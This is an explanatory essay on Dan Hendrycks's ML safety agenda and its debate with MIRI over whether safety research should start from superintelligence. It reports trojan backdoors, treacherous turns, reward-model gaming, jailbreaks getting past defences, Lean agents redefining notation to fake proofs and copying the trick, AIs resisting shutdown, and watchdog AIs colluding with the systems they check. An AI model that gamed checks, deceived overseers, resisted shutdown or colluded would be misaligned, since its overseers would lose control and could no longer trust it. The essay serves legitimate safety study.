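# Dan Hendrycks's machine learning safety agenda and its dispute with AGI-focused alignment research

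## What did Dan Hendrycks want to change about AI alignment research?

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Many of its founders worried less about the software of their day than about two kinds of future systems, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. They feared that such a system could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects, a danger usually called "existential risk" or "x-risk". Through the 2010s, a small community with its own institutes, funders and internet forums did much of this work. The machine learning (ML) community, the far larger group of academic and industry researchers who publish at the big ML conferences, took little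 part.

Dan Hendrycks wanted the machine learning (ML) community to take up AI alignment research. He earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised him, and later became director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), according to the author's note in his 2023 summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He made his case mainly in two texts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered the ML community a list of research problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The next year, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts addressed to the alignment community.

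### MIRI and the effective altruists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the oldest organisation in the field and the furthest from ordinary machine learning. According to Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), MIRI's researchers held that people who build a very powerful AI must know exactly what they are doing, probably in mathematical terms, or the result will be ruin. This view led to research called agent foundations, which is mathematical work on what goals, agency and sound reasoning are, meant to come before anyone builds an AGI.

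One of its problems is how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. To pick the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of its options. It will take only one, so its reasoning about the others starts from a false assumption. This causes trouble for a program that can reason about its own source code. MIRI researchers' standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem.

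A program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It searches for proofs about its own behaviour and takes whichever action has the higher proven payoff. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the search finds a proof of P, the program takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and if the search finds it first, the program takes the $5 without making a logical mistake.

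MIRI worried that researchers who cannot say what correct reasoning looks like in such a simple case cannot check it in a superintelligence, though nobody there expected a real AI to lose money this way. In 2014, MIRI listed decision theory, the field that studies such puzzles, among the main topics of its technical agenda. Larsen thought this work was "wonderful" but doubted that it would connect with real systems before AGI arrived.

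MIRI was part of the wider alignment community of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Members of this community debated their ideas more on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum than in journals, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded much of the research. When Hendrycks began his doctorate, most safety researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, often in toy mazes ("gridworlds") or a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Most machine learning researchers worked on text and images and had no use for gridworlds or MuJoCo.

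Alignment research was a tiny field in 2022. Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on a survey of it, which they published that August and described as a best guess. They counted 11 research staff at MIRI and the equivalent of 7 to 10 full-time people at CAIS, which was then about five months old. They estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers and that DeepMind's two alignment teams had 20 to 25 people. No group in their table had more than about 35 people working on alignment, though they said they knew little about the academic work.

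### "Thousands of researchers"

Hendrycks set out his complaint most bluntly in October 2021, in a comment on his own paper for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest that Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote for the alignment community. He wrote that the paper described many problems, that ML systems would be unsafe if any of them went unsolved, and that solving them would take thousands of researchers. Even two thousand would have been about 180 times MIRI's research staff. He wanted "over one third" of the ML research community to work on safety, and the community to treat AI at least as seriously as people treat the safety of nuclear power plants. He gave no calculation for the one-third figure, which is best read as a statement of ambition.

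Hendrycks argued that an agenda devoted only to AGI could not recruit researchers on that scale, because most academics and many industry researchers would refuse to work on it. He also argued that researchers who had not yet learned to deal with existing risks would be harder to interest in unfamiliar and unprecedented ones. He therefore proposed attracting people with interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments for alignment, and then making sure the field rewarded good safety work with prestige.

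Hendrycks also had a practical reason for wanting a larger research community. Machine learning improves through many small gains, and he did not believe that "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce enough of them. More people would also make safety methods cheaper, and companies adopt cheap methods more readily. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also argued for starting soon, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. Finding the faults in safety methods takes time as well. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem passed peer review in the nineteenth century and stood for years before a mathematician found the flaw. Regulators can also demand more of companies once researchers have working solutions.

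Hendrycks wrote that the alignment community had to give up "textbook territorialism" and welcome very able researchers who did not post on its forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He objected to people who sneered at work on near-term problems, such as adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. This was a popular topic at machine learning conferences, but alignment researchers tended to regard it as ordinary engineering. Hendrycks thought it was directly relevant to their own fears. If one AI system is trained to maximise a score that another AI system computes, training rewards it for finding inputs that the scorer gets wrong, as an attacker does.

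Some independent evidence supports his picture of two groups that did not read each other's work. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter announced Hendrycks's new ML Safety Newsletter, a monthly round-up of empirical papers. Shah, who was probably as widely read as anyone in alignment, welcomed it because he had no time to read those papers after his other alignment reading, and found them hard to summarise because he did not work in those areas. Larsen wanted MIRI to expand and to do more mentoring and outreach.

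Larsen noticed a weakness in recruiting researchers through prestige. He feared that entrants to a CAIS research competition would look for whatever won under its rules, whether or not it would work on an AGI. Hendrycks was betting that if the problems were well chosen, the winning methods would be close enough to ones that would work on an AGI. This bet separated him from MIRI much more than any disagreement about how dangerous AI might become.

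### Leaving out the word "AGI"

Hendrycks believed in AGI and took x-risk seriously, though the 2021 paper alone could give the opposite impression. He also knew EA from the inside when he criticized it. By his own account, he went into AI to reduce x-risk on the advice of Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy. The alternative was to work in trading and donate his earnings to good causes. An Open Philanthropy fellowship helped pay for his doctorate, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

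Hendrycks told the newsletter's readers that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate people. They had also kept existential risks implicit, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead, "to prevent needless dismissiveness". Alignment researchers had been discussing inner optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system whose goals differ from the ones its designers set. The paper approaches the same idea through systems theory and the maxim that "intrasystem goals come first", because Hendrycks expected that route to convince more people. In the newsletter he then went through the problems one by one and explained how each related to existential risk.

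| Problem | Reason given in the paper | Reason given in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Warning operators of hazards, as at a nuclear plant, and flagging misuse | Catching engineered microbes, deceptive AI and rogue AI |
| Hidden functions in models | Attackers can plant secret triggers; a model might learn to evade its monitors, as Volkswagen's cars evaded emissions tests | Avoiding a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop |
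| Clarifying values | New ethical questions, such as how to share out vaccines, show up faults in our stated goals | People might lock in bad values, or repeat a moral catastrophe across the cosmos |
| Cybersecurity | Hackers could seize control of ML systems or damage power grids | The spread of powerful models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

It is easy to argue that this was not candid. The authors asked readers to set priorities for a whole field but withheld the consideration that mattered most to at least one author. The explanation later appeared in an alignment newsletter, whose subscribers needed it least. An academic who took up anomaly detection to make hospitals safer might reasonably have wanted to know that one of the people recommending it had rogue AI in mind.

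Still, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is more open about existential risk than Hendrycks's own description suggests. It defines ML safety research as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". It describes future models that deceive their overseers and hide the deception, and it mentions self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that can emerge unintended. The appendix rates the importance of twelve problems from one to three. A problem gets a two if progress on it would directly reduce the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes", and a three if those catastrophes are among the more plausible ones. All twelve get at least a two, and five get a three. The ratings effectively rank the problems by existential risk, though they aren't labeled that way.

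The reasons in the middle column of the table are also real. A researcher can want a face-recognition gate without a secret trigger, and do good work on the problem, without having an opinion about human extinction. The paper's wording was tactful and incomplete, and I do not think the evidence supports calling it a deception or anything else harsher. The factual premise behind that wording is weakly supported. Hendrycks asserted that a franker paper would have put readers off, and Hendrycks and Woodside repeated in 2022 that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive", but neither statement came with a survey or any other measurement of what ML researchers thought.

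The reticence about AGI and existential risk (x-risk) lasted less than a year. Pragmatic AI Safety discussed both openly from its first post, and its fifth revisited the 2021 paper's research areas, added a few, and explained how each related to x-risk. Hendrycks and Woodside criticized the older mathematical research, which they thought had made little progress and could not absorb many newcomers, but they called their own approach a complement to existing work. A companion paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, appeared in June 2022 and included an appendix on speculative hazards to orient newcomers. Its academic format made the argument accessible to the ML community too.

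### AGI and effective altruism since 2025

By 2025 Hendrycks was using "superintelligence" and "AGI", terms he had once avoided, in his titles. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, treats superintelligence as a matter of national security. *A Definition of AGI*, which he wrote with many co-authors, defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. To make the term measurable, the paper splits that thinking into separate abilities and scores existing models on each. Hendrycks had recommended the same approach to safety researchers in 2021, but had kept the concept of AGI out of what he proposed to them.

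His criticism of EA also changed. In 2021 he had found the community too small and too closed for the job. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argued that people with EA roots had too much power inside AI companies and that their ethics made them dangerous. He objected to total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. On this view, if AIs become sentient and can get more pleasure from a watt of electricity than a person can, resources should go to AIs even if this harms humanity. A utilitarian employee forced to choose between human survival and a vast amount of AI happiness might put survival at risk. Hendrycks called this an insider threat and suggested that the US government might block such people's influence once AI can automate most AI research.

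The reasoning about what utilitarianism implies is stronger than the evidence about what anyone would do. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it covers the whole industry rather than effective altruists. Much of the other evidence consists of marriages, a shared house and old institutional ties, which show only that these people know each other. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

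The person who posted *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* on the EA Forum recommended the essay as a well-informed account of views that some effective altruists hold. One commenter objected that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian may well doubt that AIs would have good lives, or any experience at all. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes where it leads, as slave owners might once have done. Another argued that anyone who wants a future full of happy AIs still has to solve alignment first, since a misaligned superintelligence would not work for anyone's wellbeing.

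Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has found common ground with MIRI. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, the Center announced that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI behind a reputation for safety. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed it too.

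## Which problems did the agenda give to machine learning researchers, and what has come of them?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sorts its research problems into four areas, using safety engineering's distinction between hazards and risks. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a wet floor. The risk also depends on how many people cross it and how badly a fall would injure them. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), the fifth post of Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote this as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

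In a footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues used a wet floor to explain how the four areas differ. Robustness research tries to make AI systems sturdier, just as young adults usually survive a fall better than elderly people do. Monitoring research tries to give the operators of AI systems warnings, like a sign that keeps people who heed it off the floor. Systemic safety, first called "External Safety", works on the surroundings in which people build and use AI, like a fan that dries the floor from outside. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. The footnote has no floor example for alignment, but a tile that grips when wet would fit.

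### One problem from each area

Rare events are one of the two robustness problems. A self-driving car must stop at stop signs, but it will also encounter stop signs printed on shirts, attached to open gates, and held upside down by traffic officers. By 2021, cars trained on petabytes of driving data still could not handle all such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed simulated environments that reproduce the structure of rare events, so that researchers can find where a system fails.

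The monitoring problems in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" included helping operators know when to trust a model and when to overrule it. A weather model is "calibrated" if it rains on 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks tended to be overconfident, especially on data unlike their training data. The paper suggested teaching them to give calibrated probabilities for whole sentences and paragraphs, and to give conditional probabilities, such as a 60% chance of one event if another happens and a 25% chance if it doesn't.

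The alignment problems begin with the difficulty of writing down what people want. Clicks and watch time are easy to measure, so companies build recommender systems to maximise them, sometimes at the expense of users' wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed training models to estimate wellbeing directly and having the systems maximise those estimates.

For systemic safety, Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed machine learning systems that forecast political and military events for leaders in a crisis. They pointed to the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments nearly caused a catastrophe even though nuclear weapons worked reliably. Researchers could test a forecasting system on past events, giving it only the information that existed beforehand.

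The paper pictures the four areas as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every slice. Good alignment research would not be enough, because an AI with good goals might still misapply them in a situation unlike any in its training, or criminals might break into the computer it runs on. The formula supports the same conclusion, since halving hazard, exposure and vulnerability leaves an eighth of the risk. That arithmetic assumes the improvements are independent, but an intelligent adversary would look for a route through every slice at once. The paper calls the picture "highly simplified".

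An oil and gas engineer who took Hendrycks's online course on ML safety liked the layers but found the borders between them vague. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022), the engineer asked why a model wouldn't be aligned if its goals carried over intact from training to the real world. The engineer also suggested the answer, which is that the goals may have been wrong from the start. A robust system can dependably pursue a bad goal. Still, the areas overlap, and some of the paper's best arguments rely on that overlap.

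### Where a new researcher should start

The appendix to *Unsolved Problems* scores each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same criteria effective altruists use to set priorities. Adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, got a two for importance, a one for neglectedness and a two for tractability. It was already among the ten most popular topics at the leading conferences, so one more researcher would add little. Machine learning for cybersecurity also got a two for importance, but it got threes for neglectedness and tractability because few people published on it and the authors saw easy gains. *Unsolved Problems* warns that if everyone followed the scores, the neglected problems would soon be crowded.

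The scores are judgements, and they changed quickly. About eight months later, Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness a three for importance because, they argued, a safe superintelligence would need to be very reliable. They also added problems, including training AI systems to avoid acquiring more power than a task requires. For every problem, they listed criticisms, including some they did not accept.

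### How a reward model gets fooled

Hendrycks's claim that attacks on image classifiers bear on existential risk becomes more plausible in light of how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score. Companies then train the chatbot further to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

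Suppose one answer is worth 8 to the user and the reward model correctly scores it 8, while another is worth only 3 but the reward model scores it 9. Training favours the second answer, even if nobody intends it to. A search for high scores finds both good answers and overrated ones, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones. An attacker who alters an image until a classifier misreads it is running the same kind of search. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023), a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks described a system that optimises a proxy as "functionally adversarial" to it.

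Average accuracy is not enough when a proxy score is going to be optimised. Write v(x) for the true worth of an answer x and p(x) for its score, and suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε. Let b be the truly best answer and x* the one with the highest score, so that p(x*) ≥ p(b). Since v(x*) is at least p(x*) − ε, and p(b) is at least v(b) − ε, it follows that v(x*) ≥ v(b) − 2ε. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true worth. But ε is the worst error on any answer, and a reward model with a tiny average error may have an enormous error on unusual answers missing from its test data. Adversarial robustness research tries to shrink that worst error.

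In his talk, Hendrycks described an experiment by John Schulman and others that measures the damage from training a model on an imperfect reward. They first trained a "gold" reward model on human comparisons. The gold model then judged new pairs of answers, and a weaker proxy model learned from those judgements. They trained a language model to score highly on the proxy, and scored its answers with both reward models. Both scores rose at first, but diverged with further training. The method needs no new human ratings, but it only measures the gap between two models' scores, and the gold model has errors of its own.

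This is also why Hendrycks and Woodside doubted in 2022 that proxy gaming was a separate field. They regarded it as adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the search for unexpected abilities, applied to systems that act over many steps. They acknowledged that training image classifiers to resist attacks made them noticeably less accurate, and that researchers had so far learned little about text from methods developed for images. They also acknowledged that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case making one harder to fool would not help.

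### The trojan contest

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. A driving system with a trojan might pass every test and then ignore a stop sign that has a sticky note in one particular spot. In 2022 CAIS ran a trojan detection contest at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with prizes for finding trojans and for planting ones that no other contestant could find.

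CAIS intended the contest as a small-scale analogue of the treacherous turn, since a trojaned model also behaves well until its trigger appears. According to Larsen, perhaps 300 poisoned examples among 3 million produce the hidden behaviour, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

The engineer who reviewed the course doubted that trojans resemble deceptive models. According to an analysis by Evan Hubinger and others, a model becomes deceptive only if it has a lasting goal, understands that training is selecting it for a different goal, and expects the threat of modification to end. Poisoned data can plant a trojan without any of these conditions. Woodside, who had helped to make the course, replied in the review that a trojan is still an instruction to do a particular thing in a particular situation, and that methods for finding trojans might help to find deception. Hendrycks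 made a narrower and better argument, that researchers who can't find the trojans people plant have little hope of finding what a very clever AI hides. Failure in the contest would therefore be informative, but success would be much less so, because a mind that formed its own hidden plan might store it quite differently.

Larsen worried that entrants would win with tricks that fail on an AGI, and Woodside replied, "I pretty much agree." In an earlier comment on Larsen's survey, Woodside had described a division of labour that might contain the problem. Some people philosophise about what future systems might be like and what could go wrong. Others "concretise" those ideas by turning vague worries into benchmarks or experiments on existing models. The wider ML community then makes iterative improvements, which it is good at and which most of its papers already do. Woodside told Larsen that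 the concretisers, and to some extent grantmakers, had to make sure that only relevant work wins. If they succeed, contestants need not care about existential risk, and some of their methods can fail on later systems as long as others work.

This is a sensible way to organise a field, but it shifts the difficulty to the middle stage, on which everything depends. The people who design a benchmark in 2022 can't check it against an AGI that doesn't exist, so Woodside was relying on their judgement, just as MIRI relied on its own judgement about which mathematical puzzles mattered. However, a poor benchmark wastes only a few conference papers, and somebody can replace it the following year.

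### Did the researchers come?

Many machine learning researchers have taken up safety problems. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The 2025 share is about a fifth of Hendrycks's target of one third of the research community.

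The comparison is probably too harsh. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and put research on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category. Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues asked for in 2021, such as the work on stop signs, would fall in that second category. Such counts depend heavily on definitions and samples. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* (2024).

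It is hard to tell how much of the growth Hendrycks caused. Silva and Oduro counted only 160 safety papers from 2023, two years after *Unsolved Problems* came out, and 580 from 2024. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous and given companies commercial reasons to stop them from misbehaving. Steady recruitment would probably have produced more gradual growth.

The newcomers also mostly did not choose the topics that the ratings favoured. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, accounts for 761 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, more than any other topic. Hendrycks and Woodside had given it (under the name "transparency") the lowest possible scores for neglectedness and tractability, and complained that tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA had produced no solid results. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with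 scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. AI companies and specialist institutes often publish such work on their own websites, so the count understates how much has been done. Still, Hendrycks had hoped that ML researchers would move from familiar problems to stranger ones, but few had done so at the conferences by 2025.

### Robustness, proxy gaming and forecasting since 2022

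Researchers have studied adversarial robustness extensively, but it remains unsolved. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that no model recognised even handwritten digits as robustly as people do, and that greater general capability barely improved robustness. Researchers have since turned to language models, which attackers can "jailbreak" with prompts that get them to break their rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Carlini also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, which had asked researchers to work on this contest between attackers and defenders.

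Proxy gaming once appeared in boat-racing games and now appears in expensive professional work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes AI agents proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A filter blocked four commands that would have made cheating easy, but it allowed agents to define their own notation. One agent found that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols, without changing the text, so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

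The spread of reward hacking between agents matters as much as the loopholes that allow it. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), agents began to cheat automated checks without outside prompting, and the cheating spread very easily to other agents. The proposed explanation is that agents pick up norms from a shared record or chat, where an accepted cheat shows them what the group tolerates. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but many agents kept trying.

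Hendrycks and colleagues described a single optimiser optimising a single proxy. Their account leaves out this kind of spread between agents, but it anticipated the rest. Greater general capability has made the problem worse in one respect, because an agent must know Lean very well to find a loophole in its notation, though it has probably also produced better reviewers. Reviewers that catch cheats provide monitoring, but they don't fix the alignment failure that makes the agents persist. This is a fair argument for the Swiss cheese model, which layers several imperfect safeguards.

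Forecasting has gone much better than its proponents expected. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside called it "fairly outside the capabilities of current models" and said that few people cared about it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues described a system that searches for relevant news, has a language model make several forecasts and combines them. They reported that it came close, on average, to the combined forecast of the people on competitive forecasting sites. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, was one of those colleagues.

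Safety researchers deserve only part of the credit. They worked on benchmarks and on methods for search and aggregation, but the system ran on general-purpose language models, which were improving at almost everything. Hendrycks and Woodside had thought that forecasting might be fairly separate from general intelligence, since clever people are often poor forecasters. They also listed the opposing criticism that prediction is the essence of intelligence, and the results favour that view. The work was originally meant to help political leaders avoid rash decisions in a crisis, but accuracy tests can't measure whether leaders would listen to the forecasts.

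## Should safety research start from superintelligence or from today's systems?

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to study today's systems partly because they distrusted the alternative, which they called asymptotic reasoning in the fourth post of Pragmatic AI Safety. It means judging safety work by assuming that some capability has no limit. People who reason this way may dismiss a problem because they assume future systems will solve it, or dismiss a safeguard because an infinitely powerful adversary would defeat it. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this a useful exercise but a bad basis for every research agenda.

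Researchers who begin with a superintelligence often ask how to prove it safe, but Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that anyone could prove such things about deep learning. Computer security engineers work without such proofs and try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. For example, nobody has proved that RSA, a widely used encryption method, is unbreakable.

Starting from superintelligence also deprives researchers of feedback. Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so it is hard to design an experiment that shows whether the work is making progress. Researchers who start there tend to imagine a single superintelligence facing humanity, but several might restrain each other, or a narrower AI might threaten humanity sooner by designing a biological weapon. Their work also does very little to build a safety culture among the engineers who will build AI, meaning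 shared habits of noticing, reporting and preventing dangerous failures. In a crisis, politicians will want measures that already work.

### Goodhart's law, attackers and defenders

Goodhart's law states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. Alignment researchers sometimes take this to mean that optimising any measure hard enough ends in catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this reading far too strong, since it implies that nobody could ever give a powerful AI a safe goal. Companies maximise profit, a poor proxy for the public good, but in many countries large companies do not hire hitmen to kill competitors' executives, because governments watch and punish them. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that a proxy needs other systems to counter its abuse, and that its errors must shrink or become harder to exploit as the optimiser gets stronger.

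This only works if the defenders keep up, so Hendrycks and Woodside cared more about the gap between attacking and defending systems than about how capable either would become. If the two start out equal, and the attacker's ability doubles every year while the defender's grows by half, then after five years the defender is more than seven times as capable as it was, but the attacker is more than four times as capable as the defender. The prospect of excellent defences in the future is therefore no reason to neglect defence now. By the same logic, it is a mistake to imagine an infinitely capable attacker facing a defender of fixed ability.

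Hendrycks and Woodside also answered an argument by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that people have been finding loopholes in tax law for 6,000 years, so a more intelligent AI will find a way around any restriction. They replied that tax law consists of rules precise enough for a simple program to apply, while criminal law also uses standards, such as "reasonable" and "intent", which a judge or jury must interpret. Guilty people usually go free because the evidence was weak or the court misread it, and seldom because they found a loophole in the definition of homicide. Neural networks can learn fuzzy concepts like "reasonable", so one AI could hold another to a standard. Hendrycks and Woodside added that the AI being judged must not be too much more intelligent than the one judging it, a condition MIRI expected to fail.

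### What is an extra nine worth?

Some alignment researchers argued that humanity has only one chance to get safety right, so a method either works or it doesn't. Hendrycks and Woodside replied that the probability of extinction is a matter of degree, even though extinction itself is all-or-nothing, and that going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe is very valuable.

If the percentages refer to a single year, and the yearly risk of extinction p is constant and independent from year to year, then the chance that extinction comes in year n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and the expected survival time is 1/p years. A civilisation that is 99.9% safe each year can expect to last about 1,000 years, and one that is 99.99% safe about 10,000. The first has a 37% chance of surviving its first thousand years, and the second has a 90% chance.

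But the arrival of superintelligence might be a single dangerous period unlike the years before it. Suppose that period has a 50% chance of killing everyone. An extra nine of safety in ordinary years would still multiply how long a civilisation that survives the period can expect to last, but it would not reduce the 50% risk unless the same methods also worked during that period. MIRI's leading figures argued that they probably would not.

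### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people, so he was not asking for proofs of safety. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called the search for provable guarantees "silly". Both men's arguments are about when researchers can learn from their mistakes, and the complaint about proofs does not address them.

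Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky thought that humanity could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again. Researchers can study weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may not show up in them. For example, an AI has no real option of overthrowing its operators until it is strong enough to succeed.

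This directly challenges the use of microcosms, small problems that share the structure of larger ones. In their second post, Hendrycks and Woodside compared them to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could deliberately produce future problems early, as CAIS tried to do with trojans. But he said that they would have to foresee every lethal problem, reproduce each one in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems, which "sounds possibly kinda hard". Engineers using a wind tunnel, by contrast, already know how air behaves on the road.

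Both men expected many safeguards to fail together, and their main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favored hunger and sexual desire because they led people to leave descendants. This worked while people had few ways to satisfy those drives that didn't also help them reproduce. Then human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people invented contraception.

Soares called the equivalent moment in AI development a "sharp left turn" and illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind. OpenMind trains its AI in video games to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters shut it down, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The AI also answers moral questions well, and its makers conclude that alignment was easy. Then it becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as biotechnology. Its skills carry over, but its willingness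 to be shut down does not, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

Soares's explanation was that a reasoner learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from very different tasks, and that mistakes in reasoning lead to bad results for it whatever its goals. He saw no similar force that would pull an AI's goals towards the ones its makers intended.

Evolution is only one example, though, and natural selection could not look ahead or correct course. Soares accepted that human designers have this advantage but doubted that current proposals used it enough. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision an AI has, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

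Soares also conceded that his theory had an "inconvenient property": most of the warning evidence he expected had already arrived, so sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. Good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, but a technical understanding of intelligence might. So might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the levels in advance. The danger he described could be real even if it is hard to test for, but that difficulty is the lack of feedback that Hendrycks and Woodside complained about. It makes it hard to know whether Soares's preferred research is succeeding.

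### Bridges and elevators

One practical disagreement was over image classifiers. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had built a benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word, so a classifier could learn to use either one. In other pictures they conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. A good algorithm would detect that either feature could explain the labels and prompt a person to specify which one mattered. Armstrong said that after many years of work he had come to expect the next insights from experiments, because philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now.

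Soares reproduced the exchange in a follow-up post on the "hard bits" of alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that making a classifier cautious and making an AGI safe were different problems, "like building a safe bridge vs. building a safe elevator". Soares thought that having an AI ask for clarification was worth implementing and that it would be embarrassing not to try. But this presupposes an AI that already cares about the answer, and he wanted to know how to produce one that would still care after a sudden jump in its abilities. Armstrong and Gorman hoped that some of their methods would carry over, but they had no argument that the methods must.

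### Can AI systems police each other?

Hendrycks and Woodside's preferred defences included AI watchdogs, lie detectors and artificial consciences that could block an agent's harmful actions. One commenter on the fourth post objected that a watchdog is another AI that somebody has to align, so if nobody knows how to align the first AI, adding a watchdog might only create a second alignment problem.

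The objection is weaker if the watchdog has an easier job than the system it watches. A lie detector, for example, doesn't need to be able to run a company or design a drug. But an easier job doesn't help if the systems cooperate against their owners, as Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent ones to do. In his example, an AI whose hidden goal is to make staples designs a nanosystem, and an AI whose hidden goal is to make paperclips checks the design. The designer offers to share the universe with any checker that approves it. If the checker can verify the promise by examining the designer's reasoning, it has a good reason to approve. Humans are left out of the deal because they cannot verify such promises.

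In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside took collusion more seriously than the idea that attackers always beat defenders. They wanted designers to make collusion as unlikely as possible, for instance through research on honest AI, but they gave no method that would reliably prevent it. They were right that collusion is not inevitable among systems with different goals and limited insight into each other. Yudkowsky's example requires very advanced reasoners, so watchdogs could still be valuable for some time before AI reaches that level.

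### The dispute over theory

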